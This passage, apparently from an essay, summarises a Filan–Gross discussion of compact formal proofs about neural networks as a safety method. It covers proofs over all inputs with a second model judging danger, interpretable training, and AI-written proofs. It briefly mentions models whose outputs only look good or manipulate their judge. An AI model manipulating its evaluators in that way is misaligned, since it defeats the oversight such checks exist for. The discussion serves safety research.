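A compact proof about a language model would most naturally bound its loss on a collection of text. Filan objected that such a bound wouldn't address the hardest problems in AI safety. A model with low loss on its training data might still do something catastrophic in a future situation that is hard to find in advance, or produce answers that only look good.

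Gross responded to the first problem by proposing a wider set of inputs. The proof could cover all sequences of tokens up to a certain length, and the property could be that a second model, when asked whether the first model's output is dangerous, always outputs "no". Compact proofs divide inputs into cases, so it is easy to give some cases more weight or to require that no input leads to failure. Gross acknowledged that the bounds might become much worse.

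Widening the set of inputs helps only if the proof allows no exceptions, or almost none. Nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary are gibberish. Even if people sent a model 10²⁰ different texts of this length, those texts would make up only about one in 10⁴⁶⁷⁹ of the possible sequences. A proof that the model is safe on 99.9999% of all sequences could therefore miss every text that anyone will ever send. In that respect, it would be less informative than a bound on training data.

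On the second problem, Gross argued that the second model doesn't have to be very trustworthy, because people would also learn from the proof itself. A sufficiently compact proof would reveal the main reasons the outputs pass the test, which might be that they are good or that they manipulate whoever is judging them. Gross hoped that the parts of the model that matter for a rough test of safety would also matter for real safety. He based this on a general link between compression and generalisation, but the proven version of that link covers only average performance on similar data.

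Filan doubted that a very capable model would have such a simple explanation, since it would presumably succeed by searching hard for solutions. Gross answered that a compact proof about such a model would give us a general understanding of how that kind of search works, far beyond what anyone has now. This made Filan "way more pessimistic" about achieving such proofs, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

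I find no way to settle this from the existing proofs, which all concern small networks or parts of networks.

### Changing the model to suit the proof

In 2025, Gross said he didn't expect compact proofs for deployed models unless developers trained those models to be more interpretable. The exception would be a proof that runs the model on nearly every input and merges a few almost identical cases. For very high-stakes uses, developers might be willing to change a model until it fits the available explanations. Gross saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs in this way, though he expected it to be very difficult.

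He thought it would usually be better to prove things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. For example, a general model could write an ordinary program to control a critical system, and the proof would cover only that program. The program would be much smaller than the model and easier to run and analyse. If a critical task did depend on a neural network, he would first simplify the network and learn how it works, then have an AI system write a new program that works on the same principles.

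Filan pointed out that many critical systems still rely on people, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, apparently because they do the job better than any verifiable program. The same might be true of large neural networks, and Gross accepted that possibility. In that case, a proof would require one AI system that can do the task and another that understands the first well enough to explain why it is safe.

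### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now write proofs for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Gross thought in 2025 that leading models were nearly good enough to write long, routine proofs about software. Such proofs have typically taken 10 to 100 lines for every line of code. The Linux operating system has about 30 million lines, so a proof about it might need between 300 million and 3 billion. AI systems might be able to write that many lines, which is far more than human experts could.

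This could spare researchers from designing each compact proof by hand, but it can't produce a short proof where none exists. Whether one exists depends on the network, the property and the rules for checking proofs.

Better searches may still find shorter proofs, so every proof length reported so far is only an upper limit on the shortest possible. Gross thought there might be undiscovered tricks even for the networks that find the largest number. A very capable system might also try thousands of strategies and find only vacuous bounds. That would not be conclusive evidence against a short proof, but it would be better evidence than one team's unsuccessful translation of the coset explanation.

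Someone also has to check the proofs, and proof assistants can slow down sharply as programs grow. Gross's doctoral thesis included a case where checking would have taken over 4 million years. He blamed this almost entirely on inefficient proof assistants, so better software could fix much of it.

Filan raised the concern that a proof written by an AI system might also teach its readers nothing. Gross replied that a compact proof would at least show that a short explanation exists, and that the remaining work would be to translate it from mathematics into terms people understand. He thought the translation might require a very compact proof, perhaps one that separates the account of the idealised model from the bounds on how far the real model departs from it.
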